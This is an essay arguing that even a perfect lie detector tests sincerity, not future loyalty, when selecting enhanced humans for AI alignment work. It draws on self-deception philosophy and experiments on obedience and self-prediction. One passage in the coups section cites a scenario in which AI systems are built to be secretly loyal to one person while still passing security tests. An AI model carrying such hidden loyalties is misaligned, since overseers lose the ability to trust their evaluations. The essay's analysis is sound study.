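# Why Detecting Sincerity Does Not Establish Future Loyalty

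## What a perfect lie detector would show

Human intelligence amplification is the attempt to make people much better at solving problems, through gene editing, brain implants or methods not yet invented. A few researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI see it as a way to avoid those dangers, by making some people far more capable than today's best scientists and having them work out how to build AI safely. Such people would hold unusual power, so the rest of humanity would want to know which of them to trust. Reliable lie detection seems to solve this problem, because if candidates couldn't lie about their intentions, selectors could choose only the loyal ones.

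Loyalty here means keeping a commitment to other people's interests or rules when breaking it has become possible and attractive. Sincerity requires only that speakers believe what they are saying when they say it. Even an infallible lie detector tests for sincerity, not loyalty.

### What the enhancement proposal asks for

The enhanced people would work on the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI reliably pursue what its makers want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the problem is solvable in principle, but that when present-day researchers feel sure of a solution, their confidence is poor evidence of having one at our level of intelligence, much as alchemists felt sure they could make gold. Someone a step or two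 beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalising and expect an idea to work only when it does. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. They also want governments to shut down frontier AI development first, since the enhanced researchers might need decades.

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen came to a similar view after working on the same problem for seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He concluded that neither he nor anyone else alive was clever enough to solve it, as *Mother Jones* reported in *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (2026). He has since founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to make the case for editing the genes of human embryos. His essay *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects every reason he can think of why amplification might make things worse, defines "strong" amplification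 as a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius or a genius one of the smartest people in the world.

Nobody can yet do this to an adult. In Mint's *From Musk to Meta*, from early 2026, Marcello Ienca, who teaches AI ethics and neuroscience at the Technical University of Munich, points to studies in which stimulating the brain through a headset slightly improved concentration and memory. Implants that raise intelligence remain a hope for "one day". The neuroscience advances that *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* highlights are medical, and concern addiction, neurodegenerative disease and restoring sight.

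Work on embryos is further along, though still far from the goal. In June, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that researchers had edited human zygotes, which are single-cell embryos. Companies already sell embryo screening that they say predicts IQ. But as of April 2026, according to Mother Jones, no approved genetic therapy had involved editing reproductive cells, and every developed country bans or tightly restricts the editing of embryos. Embryo methods also produce babies. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen considers the objection that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, arrives within a decade or two, brilliant people born today would still be children.

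The enhancement method also affects when researchers can use a lie detector. They can test an adult volunteer before enhancing her, but they can test someone enhanced as an embryo only after she has grown up.

### Why anyone would want to verify these people

The most concrete worry is a seizure of power. *AI-enabled coups*, by researchers at the organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let one person or a tiny group take over even an established democracy. A leader with sufficiently capable machines would not need the human supporters that coup leaders have always relied on. In one scenario, the head of an AI project builds systems that are secretly loyal to him and still pass their security tests. People recruited because they understand AI better than anyone else would be well placed to do the same.

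A second worry, which Benson-Tilsen raises in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, is that society might be worse at noticing when unusually intelligent people are mistaken, lying, deceiving or overconfident, and worse at punishing them when they misbehave. (He says he doesn't believe everything on his list.) A perfect lie detector would catch the lies, but not the mistakes or the overconfidence, and people can be mistaken or overconfident about themselves.

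A commenter on *New cause area*, a March 2026 post in which Benson-Tilsen urges philanthropists to fund amplification, argued that people afraid of "unaligned" AI should be just as afraid of "unaligned" superintelligent humans, who come with tribal loyalties and biases. Yudkowsky and Soares are less worried because they expect modestly enhanced people to keep ordinary human motives. They still call it reasonable to fear a power grab, and they say that the people should start out visibly altruistic, the enhancement should go slowly, and the institution around them should have good incentives. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they claim only that humans "seem to have a chance" of telling the truly kind from the somewhat sociopathic. A lie detector appears to make that judgement much more reliable.

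Testing candidates also helps only if somebody controls who receives the enhancement. Benson-Tilsen instead assumes open access for all, because he thinks picking recipients for their moral goodness is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He may well be right, but suppose a gatekeeper exists who can turn candidates away.

### The lie-detector proposal

One proposal, posted to an online forum, is to scan the brains of AGI researchers while asking them what they understand by respect for democratic values, whether they would still show it once AGI had made them very powerful, and whether they are spies. According to the proposal, the scanner would not have to be perfect, because a suspicious reading would only prompt a closer look at that person.

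In his answer to the website Edge's annual question, the writer Sam Harris argued that reading minds is hard, but that finding out whether people are representing their own thoughts honestly is much easier, and that scientists will almost surely learn to do it. He imagined courtrooms and boardrooms with detectors behind the panelling, "zones of obligatory candor" that decent people would pass through without a second thought. He conceded that brain imaging might never yield a cheap or covert detector. He still thought that lying about the weightiest matters would soon be practically impossible, partly because people would expect detectors wherever the stakes were high.

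This section assumes a lie detector that never errs. No drug or training defeats it, and it works on people much cleverer than whoever built it. Whether any scanner will become that good is a separate question, but assuming one will makes the case for verification as strong as possible. Even this detector shows only whether a statement matches what the speaker currently believes.

This device detects less than the one in *Deception detection machines*, a thought experiment about questioning an AI, where a light turns red at any intentional deception and the chance of a miss is about 1 in 10^40. The narrower device misses speakers who deceive by carefully choosing statements they believe are true. An examiner can catch most of this deception by also asking, "Have you said anything today in order to mislead me?" Neither device detects honest mistakes.

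People also use "lie detector" for two different imaginary machines. Suppose an engineer says that a dam will hold. One machine would check whether the dam will hold, and the other would check whether she believes it will. A machine that works by examining the speaker has to be the second kind, because examining her can't reveal the condition of the concrete. She would pass if she sincerely believed that a cracked dam would hold.

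If a speaker passes a perfect lie detector when she says "I would never abuse this power," the test establishes that she believes the claim, but the selectors want to know whether it is true. This difference is easy to forget when the claim is about the speaker herself. Both the claim and the belief seem to be about her own mind, so checking one seems to check the other. How strongly her belief supports the claim depends on which claim the examiner chose.

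### Three questions that sound alike

"Are you planning to seize power?" asks about something in the present. A plan is an intention with some thought about how to carry it out, and a person who has one generally knows it. But a plan can be half-formed, and someone who intends to take temporary charge until the danger has passed may not think of that as seizing power. An examiner can get around these ambiguities with plain factual questions, such as whether the person has copied any of the project's code or talked to anyone about acting without the board. With a perfect device, an hour of such questioning would expose nearly every conspirator in the building. "Are you a spy?" is also a question about the present. *Ahead of the Curve*, in The Humanist, presents another such use as appealing: randomly testing government officials about illegal influence on their work. An official who had taken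 a bribe would know it.

A candidate who answers "Will you seize power?" is making a forecast. A perfect lie detector can confirm that she is honestly reporting what she expects to do, but it cannot detect the future event. Similarly, testing a weather forecaster who predicts a dry weekend would show only whether he expects one.

Unlike a weather forecaster, a person who says "I will hand over the results" is partly announcing a decision that helps bring the result about. Her sincere promise is therefore usually better evidence of what she will do than a bystander's guess. But her decision has to last until the day it applies, and she can still change it then.

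A candidate has even less to go on when asked "Would you seize power if you could?", because she has never had the chance and so has no past behaviour to consult. She has to imagine the situation and notice what she seems to do in it. If she is tested before enhancement, she also has to predict what a cleverer version of herself would decide, for reasons she may not yet be able to follow, so even a sincere answer may be a guess.

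The forum proposal's question about democratic values is of this third type. The selectors need this question answered most, but the device would help them much less with it than with the question about spying. Asking candidates what they mean by "respecting democratic values" does help with a different problem, since two candidates can sincerely say yes to the same sentence and have different things in mind.

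A better examiner would also ask how confident candidates are, with a question such as "How likely do you think it is that you'd keep your word?" The device can verify a sincere "about 80%" as easily as a sincere "certain". This gives selectors more information about each candidate, but they could misread it. A candidate who says "certain" may know herself very well or may never have thought hard about the matter, and the device gives the same reading in both cases. Selectors who prefer the firmer answer could therefore turn away the more self-aware person.

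### From a sincere statement to loyal conduct

Passing a perfect lie detector test would show that a candidate is sincere. Her sincerity leads to loyal conduct only if what she believes about herself is true, her commitment survives the effects of enhancement, power and time, and she acts on it. People sometimes behave loyally for other reasons, such as fear of the law or never having an opportunity to be disloyal, but when the prediction rests on sincerity, modest doubts about each of the three conditions compound.

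Selectors test a hypothetical biologist, Ruth, before her enhancement. The examiner asks whether she plans to use the project for her own ends, and she says no. The examiner then asks whether she will hand every result to the oversight board, including results she thinks the board will mishandle, and she says yes. Both answers pass because she believes them.

Six years later, Ruth is the only person who fully understands the design the project has produced. The board votes to share it with a government she considers reckless. She doesn't send it, and when the board asks, she tells them openly that she won't. From then on, the most powerful technology in the world is in the hands of one person whom nobody chose for that role. One of Harris's detectors hidden in the boardroom would have found no lie, because Ruth has not told one at any point in the story.

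Any of the three steps could have failed, and the failures would look the same to the board. Ruth may never have had the willingness to defer that she described. Before the test she had never disagreed with an overseer about anything important, so she may have mistaken a habit of agreeing for a readiness to obey. Or she may have had that willingness and lost it over six years of watching the board struggle to follow her explanations. Or she may still have it, and she thinks she ought to send the file and meant to send it that morning, but couldn't make herself do it.

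Testing Ruth again every month could help, because it replaces a forecast with repeated questions about the present. How much it helps depends on how her loyalty might fail. If her commitment wore away gradually, a monthly test would probably catch it, because at some point she would honestly answer that she was no longer sure. If she was wrong about herself from the start, she would keep giving the same sincere but false answer until the vote. If she falters only at the last moment, she would pass every test, including one on the morning of the vote.

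## How people come to hold sincere but false beliefs about themselves

Ruth, the biologist who promised to hand every result to the oversight board, may simply have made an innocent mistake about herself. People's mistakes about themselves tend to be flattering. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) cites ample evidence that the average person thinks they are more skilful, better-looking and kinder than other people. Loyalty is similar enough to kindness that candidates will probably overrate theirs too, and so give the answer that gets them chosen. Selectors therefore can't count on overestimates and underestimates of loyalty roughly cancelling out.

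Self-deception means holding a false belief, often about oneself, because it is welcome or useful rather than because the evidence supports it. Philosophers disagree about most of the details, including whether self-deceivers really hold the false belief, and the answer affects what a perfect lie detector would find.

### Lying to oneself or misreading the evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains the problems with treating self-deception as ordinary lying in which one person plays both parts. A liar knows the truth while the victim believes the falsehood, so someone who lies to herself would have to believe both at once. She would also have to carry out a plan to fool herself without noticing it, since the plan would fail if she noticed.

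Some philosophers keep the comparison with lying and avoid the paradoxes by dividing the person into parts, such as an earlier and a later self. In one example, an official involved in something illegal destroys the records and writes false diary entries, knowing that she will probably forget doing it. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads her diary and sincerely concludes that she is innocent. She never believes in her guilt and her innocence at the same time. The example is coherent, but most self-deception seems to happen much faster, as when a philosopher goes on believing that her article is excellent while reading accurate criticisms of it in the rejection letter.

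Other philosophers explain self-deception by dividing the mind into parts, one of which deceives another. Their proposals range from Amélie Rorty's nearly independent sub-agents, with their own beliefs and intentions, to Donald Davidson's modest boundary between conflicting attitudes. Critics object that these theories replace one puzzle about the mind with another.

Alfred Mele thinks people can deceive themselves without planning to. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) calls his position deflationary and says that he can explain self-deception "without the assistance of mental exotica". On his view, wanting something to be true changes how a person collects and reads the evidence about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* describes one of his mechanisms, positive misinterpretation, in which people take a fact as support for what they want to believe,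 though without the desire they would easily see that it counts against it. Mele's example is a man in love who decides that the woman who keeps turning him down is playing hard to get, without ever having known the truth and hidden it from himself.

According to Mele, a person deceives herself if she holds a false belief, her motives bias how she handles the relevant evidence, this biased handling produces the belief, and her evidence better supports the opposite belief. He later added the conditions that she consciously thinks there is a significant chance she is wrong and that she mistakenly regards her reasoning as careful and well directed.

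José Luis Bermúdez objects that Mele's account of self-deception, which relies on desire without any intention to deceive oneself, explains too much. People want many things to be true without coming to believe them, and Bermúdez argues that an intention to deceive oneself would explain why desire biases only some beliefs. Mele answers that people weigh, usually without thinking about it, how bad each kind of mistake would be for them. Josh loves a particular chocolate and doesn't want to learn that its maker exploits farmers. He has little to lose by wrongly dismissing the accusation, but if he wrongly believed it he would give up a food he loves for nothing, so he demands far more proof of exploitation than of innocence. If Josh worked for a fair-trade organisation and would lose credibility by eating the wrong chocolate, he would notice evidence of exploitation much sooner, even though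 he would still want it to be false. Bermúdez replies that even when people have this much reason to avoid one mistake over the other, they don't always deceive themselves. Mele's defenders concede this, but point out that appealing to intentions leaves the same gap, since nobody can say why people form them in some cases and not in others.

The account of how the consequences of error shape belief has a discouraging implication for choosing whom to trust. A candidate who wrongly concludes that she can't be trusted, and says so, loses the most important job of her life. If she wrongly concludes that she can be trusted, the harm comes years later and falls mostly on other people. She should therefore need much more evidence to accept the unflattering belief than the flattering one. A candidate who dreads becoming a danger to others is like the Josh who works for the fair-trade organisation,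 and should be less likely to conclude wrongly that she can be trusted. That is some reason to prefer people who worry about becoming a danger to people who are insulted when asked whether they might.

### What the detector would find in a self-deceiver

Ellen says she is doing well in her biology class, but she avoids looking at her test results, hurries off when her teacher tries to speak to her, and feels dread when she gets an email with the subject line "your class performance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses her case to show how widely the theories differ on whether she believes that she is doing well.

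Mele would say yes, and would add that she also suspects she isn't, which is enough to explain the dread. She would pass a perfect lie detector test. Other philosophers, such as Robert Audi and Tamar Gendler, think that in such cases the person believes the unwelcome truth and only avows or pretends otherwise. If they are right, and the device can register a belief that the speaker isn't conscious of, she would fail.

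Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández think that a self-deceiver doesn't believe the welcome claim but does believe that she believes it. Ellen would then fail on "I am doing well" and pass on "I believe that I am doing well", so the result would depend on how the examiner words the question. Ordinary speakers use these two sentences interchangeably, and an examiner could easily do the same. Some philosophers think that it is sometimes indeterminate what a self-deceiver believes. In that case the device would have nothing definite to compare her statement with.

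The most conflicted self-deceivers, who at some level know better, might fail a well-designed examination. The self-deceivers Mele describes would pass, because they really do hold the false belief. Even they might reveal something, since one of his conditions is that they consciously think there is a significant chance they are wrong. If an examiner asked "Is there a serious chance that you're mistaken about this?", they would sincerely say yes. But a loyal and thoughtful candidate would also say yes. To tell the two apart, the examiner would have to ask which memories make the candidate doubt herself and whether she has been avoiding any of them.

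### How people explain their own choices

People also misreport themselves when they have nothing to gain. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared several pairs of stockings in a row and chose the one of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost one. They explained their choice by talking about the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered when the researchers asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the process that produced their own choice, and instead offer a plausible explanation, much as an onlooker would.

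In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and a colleague secretly reversed some of the statements in a survey of moral opinions after participants had rated them. Most participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for it.

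Ruth's interview would contain many explanations like this. If asked why she would defer to the board, she might say that she has always believed in accountability. The detector would confirm that she thinks so, but not that accountability influenced her past behaviour. People can easily be wrong about why they chose one of several identical pairs of stockings, but they may be more accurate about commitments that they have thought about for years and already made sacrifices for. Still, the experiments show that a person's sincere account of her motives is partly a guess rather than a direct observation.

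One more experiment appears to show people coming to believe a flattering guess about themselves. In *Temporal View of the Costs and Benefits of Self-Deception* (2011), Zoë Chance and colleagues gave some test-takers an answer key along with the questions. These people scored higher, then predicted that they would also do well on a later test without answers, as if they had earned the first score. This closely resembles the worry about candidates, but two of the paper's authors have since faced data-integrity inquiries over other papers, and the result should carry little weight without replications by independent teams. Experiments by other researchers better support the same worry.

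### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

False beliefs about oneself can do harm, so it is odd that evolution left people so prone to them. Some psychologists think a rosy self-image benefits people directly, by making them happier or more ambitious. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that we deceive ourselves mainly because it makes us better at deceiving other people.

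Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, developed the idea that deceiving ourselves helps us deceive others. Someone who knows she is lying may show signs of it, and she has to work hard to keep her story straight. If she believes what she is saying, she avoids both problems. If other people later find out that it was false, they will punish her less, because she didn't mean to deceive them. Self-deception can also let her show more confidence than her abilities justify, and people tend to reward confidence. Von Hippel and Trivers think one person can be both deceiver and deceived because of dissociations between mental processes, such as between conscious and unconscious memories.

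The psychologist Steven Pinker, restating Trivers's reasoning, says that the best strategy among "walking lie detectors" is to believe your own lies. The forum post *Trivers on Self-Deception* explains how selection could favor self-deception. If our ancestors were good at spotting lies, anyone who could get past them would have had the advantages of being the only plausible liar around.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections to the theory that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others. Vrij and Funkhouser point out that people are poor at detecting lies, which weakens the supposed evolutionary pressure to deceive oneself. McKay and Prelec say that simply disregarding the truth would deceive others just as well, without distorting the speaker's own view of the world. Others note that self-deceivers often deceive only themselves, and McKay and Dennett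 point to data in which observers trusted strong self-deceivers less. Funkhouser also thinks that a truth hidden in the unconscious would produce its own telltale signs. Neil Van Leeuwen sees self-deception as a by-product of how minds work, with no purpose of its own.

These are good objections to a story about human evolution, but some of them would lose their force if somebody built a perfect lie detector. It would no longer matter that people are bad at spotting lies. Disregard for the truth would no longer substitute for self-deception, because a speaker who doesn't care whether her statement is true doesn't believe it either, and she would fail the test. The detector would create the environment in which Trivers's strategy is most advantageous, whether or not our ancestors ever lived in such an environment. The question that matters for selection is then whether living people actually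 change their private beliefs when they benefit from being believed.

### What happens when being believed pays

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this in Munich with 288 participants. Everyone took a short intelligence test in an anonymous group of four. The experimenters then told half of them that they would later meet "employers" face to face, and could earn 15 euros by convincing one that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half, who would play the employers, knew nothing about this yet. Everyone then gave a confidential estimate of the chance that they were in the top two, and an honest estimate gave them the best chance of winning a small prize.

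The people who expected to have to persuade someone gave an average estimate of 62.0%, against 57.8% for the others. An accurate average would have been 50%, since exactly half of all participants are in the top two. So the prospect of the interview accounts for a little over a third of the first group's overconfidence. The 4.2-point difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), but when the economists repeated the comparison with 400 new participants, they found a somewhat larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4% (p = 0.0063). The effect was concentrated among people who thought that confidence helps in an interview. The economists found no sign that people were trying to spare themselves the guilt of lying.

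The researchers also tested whether the extra confidence persuaded employers. Before the interviews, every participant drew a coloured ball that gave a hint about their result, correct three times out of four. Luck therefore made some people more confident than others with the same result. In the interview, each contestant spoke a single sentence, saying how likely they thought it was that they had come in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by between a fifth and a third of a point, depending on the calculation method. Part of this came from contestants naming higher numbers, and part seems to have come from how they looked and sounded.

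Most contestants still lied, a result that gets less attention but matters most for the lie-detector question. On average, they told the employers a higher number than they privately believed, so a perfect detector would have caught most of them. Their beliefs had moved a few points in the convenient direction, which only made their lies slightly smaller.

In one third of the sessions, the experimenters gave employers a three-minute tutorial on spotting liars before the interviews. These employers did not seem to respond to contestants' private confidence, and they seemed better at identifying those who had done well. This would be encouraging for selectors if it were reliable, but the random hints happened to be unevenly distributed in this small group, and the economists consider the result inconclusive.

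Two other experiments look at how people change their own minds. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark, with a bonus based on how well it worked. Participants first watched a series of short videos about Mark and could stop at any time. Those who had to make him sound likeable tended to stop early if the opening videos showed him behaving well. They ended up with a better opinion of him and wrote more convincing speeches. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) paid some participants to judge their own test performance accurately and others to convince a group that they had done well. The persuaders overestimated themselves more, and when they could look up information about their performance, they searched in ways likely to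 bring good news. Soldà and colleagues also report that the resulting confidence made them more persuasive. Von Hippel is an author of both papers, so they are not independent tests of his theory, though the Munich experiments also support it.

Both mechanisms are close to what Mele describes. People can come to believe something false without deciding to if they stop looking for evidence at a convenient moment.

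Laboratory participants are often students with little at stake, and more experienced people might resist persuading themselves. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested this at four international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion and give them fifteen minutes to prepare. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries across 19 motions, right after they had prepared but before anyone spoke, and paid them for accurate answers. For a motion regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, debaters judged whether more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.

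Debaters thought such claims were more likely to be true when their being true would help the debaters' side. They also thought that teams arguing their side in other rooms were more likely to win. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. The effect was weak on a third measure, how debaters split money between charities related to the motion. These differences are about 21% as large as the average in laboratory studies, possibly because researchers choose especially divisive topics for the laboratory or because striking results are more likely to be published. But on two of the three measures, debaters differed more by the side they had spent 15 minutes preparing than by their own politics.

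The effect was about the same after debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no detectable influence on factual beliefs, and reduced debaters' overconfidence in their side by an amount that could easily be chance. More experienced and successful debaters distorted the facts less, but were just as overconfident about their side. Expert judges at the competitions predicted the bias when the researchers asked them about it, so the bias exists even though people in the debating community know about it. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side also scored higher, which is the kind of reward that Trivers's theory requires.

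These experiments concerned test scores, Mark, and facts about public policy, all of which the experimenters could check. None included questions about people's own loyalty. A promise about one's own conduct in six years' time is harder for anyone to check, including the person making it, and that should make it easier to believe a convenient answer.

### When candidates know about the test

In *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves* (2016), Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, assumes that people badly want to look good and have a limited ability to lie. The natural solution, he argues, is to believe flattering things and then report them honestly. He thinks this explains many apparent cognitive biases, and that our conscious beliefs are not mostly tuned to track reality.

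If employers had a perfect lie detector, candidates could no longer lie successfully, but those who wanted the job would still have every reason to give the answers that would get them hired. By Christiano's argument, some should therefore come to believe the false things they would otherwise have said dishonestly. Schwardmann and van der Weele similarly suggest that when employers and lenders try to uncover what applicants know, the screening itself may lead applicants to develop biased beliefs and set off an "arms race" between detection and deception.

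The Munich contestants' beliefs shifted by about five points in a hundred, which suggests that candidates' beliefs would not move much either. But the contestants could also lie, and most of them did. Candidates who couldn't get away with lying would be under more pressure to change their beliefs than anyone in these experiments, and they would have years to prepare, while the debaters had fifteen minutes. They could also get help. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about how advanced AI might change politics, Carl Shulman says he expects some people to ask AI companions to manage what they read and whom they talk to, so that they don't lose their religious or political commitments. A candidate could ask for the same help in order to become someone who passes.

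Shulman also imagines a ruling party that scores people for loyalty and uses an AI system to push the scores as high as possible. The highest scores go to people who can sincerely believe the party line and change that belief whenever the authorities want something different. Later decisions then fall to people whom the process has, in his words, "to some extent driven mad". He contrasts these people with Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking that much of it was terrible, and then refused to hold it together by force. A reliable loyalty score would have kept him out. Shulman expects leaders to face the same pressure, because they compete with one another to look loyal.

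A sincerity test is much milder than this. Selectors would presumably ask about accepting oversight, which leaves room for private disagreement, and nobody would reshape the candidates to raise their marks. But like Shulman's score, the test favours people who have no doubts. Anyone who would abuse power and still passes must be unaware that they would. This filtering doesn't depend on any theory of why self-deception evolved, and it would happen even if the test changed no candidate's beliefs.

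The effect of knowing about the test also depends heavily on how firm an answer selectors demand. Suppose that candidates' confidence in their own loyalty follows a bell curve, and that knowing about the test raises everyone's confidence by a quarter of a standard deviation, the same amount that preparing for a debate shifted debaters' views. If selectors accept any answer in what was the top half, the share who pass rises from 50% to 60%. If they set the bar so high that only 1% would have passed before, the share nearly doubles, to almost 2%. Some of the additional people who pass would be loyal, so this doesn't show that the test picks worse people. But "I am absolutely certain" becomes weaker evidence of loyalty once everyone knows that it is the winning answer.

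Several things limit how much self-persuasion can mislead an examiner. Believing something at will is difficult, for the same reason that self-deception seems paradoxical. A candidate who deliberately tries to do it will also have memories of trying, which an examiner can ask about with plain questions such as "Have you ever tried to talk yourself into this?" and "Have you avoided thinking about times when you broke a promise?" The official who falsified her diary would fail in the week when she was burning the files, but would pass a year later. Examiners can also concentrate on what candidates have done, because people can persuade themselves of falsehoods less easily about their past actions than about their future ones.

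People can also change by persuading themselves. A standard example in philosophy is an atheist who decides that belief in God is the better bet and acts like a believer until she becomes one. By then she isn't lying about her faith, and it would be odd to say that she is deceived about having it. Likewise, someone who spends years convincing herself that she would defer to the board may become more likely to defer. It is hard to know how often this happens. With a job at stake, a candidate has reason to stop as soon as she feels convinced, which takes much less work than becoming reliable.

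Selectors could also test people before they know that their sincerity matters. In Munich, knowing about the interview produced the extra confidence, so a surprise test should remove that part of the problem. It would leave the larger part, because people who had heard nothing about an interview already showed nearly two-thirds of the contestants' overconfidence.

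## How well people predict their own conduct under pressure

A surprise test would show what candidates think of themselves when they have nobody to impress. Even a perfect detector could reveal only that opinion, so selectors would depend on it being roughly right. Since the 1960s, psychologists have checked such opinions by asking people how they would behave in a difficult situation and comparing the answers with what people did in it. People usually expect to behave better than they do.

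### Refusing an authority

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man in another room a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The volunteers didn't know that the shocks were fake and the man was an accomplice. Milgram reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) that 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the last switch. Fourteen psychology students who were given a detailed description of the experiment expected, on average, that about 1% would. For his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram also asked 110 people, including psychiatrists, what they would do themselves, and all of them said they would stop before the end. The people who made these predictions were not the volunteers in the experiment.

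Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, tested a choice closer to one an employee might face. An experimenter at the VU University in Amsterdam told each of 149 students about a study of sensory deprivation in Rome. Everyone had panicked, some had hallucinated, and when two participants asked to stop, the researchers had refused because stopping would have invalidated the data. He wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message recommending it to friends without mentioning the bad effects. He then left them alone to write it. The room had a mailbox and forms from a university research committee, so anyone who objected could report him anonymously.

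Of the 149 participants, 76.5% wrote the message, 14.1% refused and 9.4% reported the experimenter. Nine of the 14 people who reported him had also written the message. A separate group of 138 students from the same university read a detailed description of the situation and said what they would do. Only 3.6% thought they would write the message, 31.9% thought they would refuse, and 64.5% thought they would report the experimenter.

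Part of the gap may come from the description, which makes the request look like an ethics question. The students in the laboratory had to recognize this for themselves while a stern man in formal clothes waited for the result. But a candidate who answers an examiner's hypothetical question is in the same position as the students who read the description.

People obey more than they expect to. In a routine dispute with confident overseers, that habit would help Ruth keep her promise to obey the board, but it would make her more likely to break it if someone else were pressuring her. A project head attempting the kind of coup that Forethought describes would probably need some of his staff to help or keep quiet. Nearly every candidate would sincerely say that she would refuse or report him. In Amsterdam, 96% of those asked said they would do something similar, but under a quarter of the students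 who faced the choice did.

Personality tests might not identify that quarter either. Bocchiaro and colleagues gave their participants a questionnaire that included a scale for honesty and humility, and found no significant differences in personality between those who obeyed, refused and reported. Only 14 people reported, though, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

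### Expecting anger and feeling fear

Woodzicka and LaFrance (*Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, 2001) asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. They told the women to write what they thought they would do, not what they thought they should do. Of the women, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 16% said they would walk out.

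The psychologists then advertised a research assistant job and had male interviewers ask the same questions of 25 of the women who applied, none of whom knew they were in an experiment. All 25 answered every question, and nobody left or reported the interviewer. About a third politely asked why he wanted to know, most of them only at the end, when he invited questions.

These were different women from the ones who had imagined the interview, and they were a little older on average. The sample of 25 was also small. But if 14% of such applicants were willing to refuse, the chance that none of the 25 would do so is only about one in forty, so the true rate is very unlikely to be anywhere near 68%.

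Among the women who imagined the interview, 27% expected to be angry and 2% expected to be afraid. Among those who sat through it, 16% reported anger and 40% reported some fear. Women who were more afraid confronted the interviewer less, while anger made no detectable difference. The women in the interview also wanted the job, whereas those filling in a questionnaire had no job to lose. The women predicting their behavior had planned around anger, which turned out to matter little, and overlooked the fear that was linked to less confrontation.

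### Daffodils, votes and spilled jigsaw pieces

Shocks and harassment are extreme. For everyday decency, the main evidence comes from Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, who wanted to know why people think they are kinder than their peers. People might be too cynical about others or too generous to themselves. Epley and Dunning found that people were too generous to themselves, and were considerably more accurate about others. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the figures, along with some from later experiments:

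| Behaviour | Forecast for self | Forecast for peers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up spilled jigsaw pieces, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping to pick them up, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

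The journalist Benedict Carey reports that the daffodil study compared students' forecasts with the same students' purchases five weeks later. The voting study also followed up the people who had made the forecasts. In the laboratory game and the jigsaw experiment, a second, equivalent group probably faced the real choice, since that is the usual design Dunning describes. The overestimates are about as large in both kinds of study, so they don't come merely from comparing different groups.

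Bystanders help less when other bystanders are present, because each takes the others' inaction as a cue. In the jigsaw experiment, which Dunning ran with Emily Balcetis, participants predicted that the presence of others would lower other people's rate of helping by 22 percentage points but would not lower their own. The actual drop was 27 points.

Dunning advises people to ask what others would do in the same situation and to assume they will do likewise. This works well for familiar acts such as buying daffodils for charity, because people have watched others vote and give and have learned roughly how often they do it. It works much less well for situations that nobody has seen before. The Amsterdam students thought that only 18.8% of their fellow students would write the message, when 76.5% of participants did, and Milgram's students were even further off. People also have no experience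 of how a group somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann would decide whether to hand over a dangerous design.

### Why a strong intention makes a poor forecast

Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed an explanation in *Self-predictions overweight the strength of current intentions* (2006). People find it hard to estimate how likely they are to do something, but easy to notice how strongly they intend to do it now. So they start from the intention and adjust too little for everything else that affects whether they will act on it.

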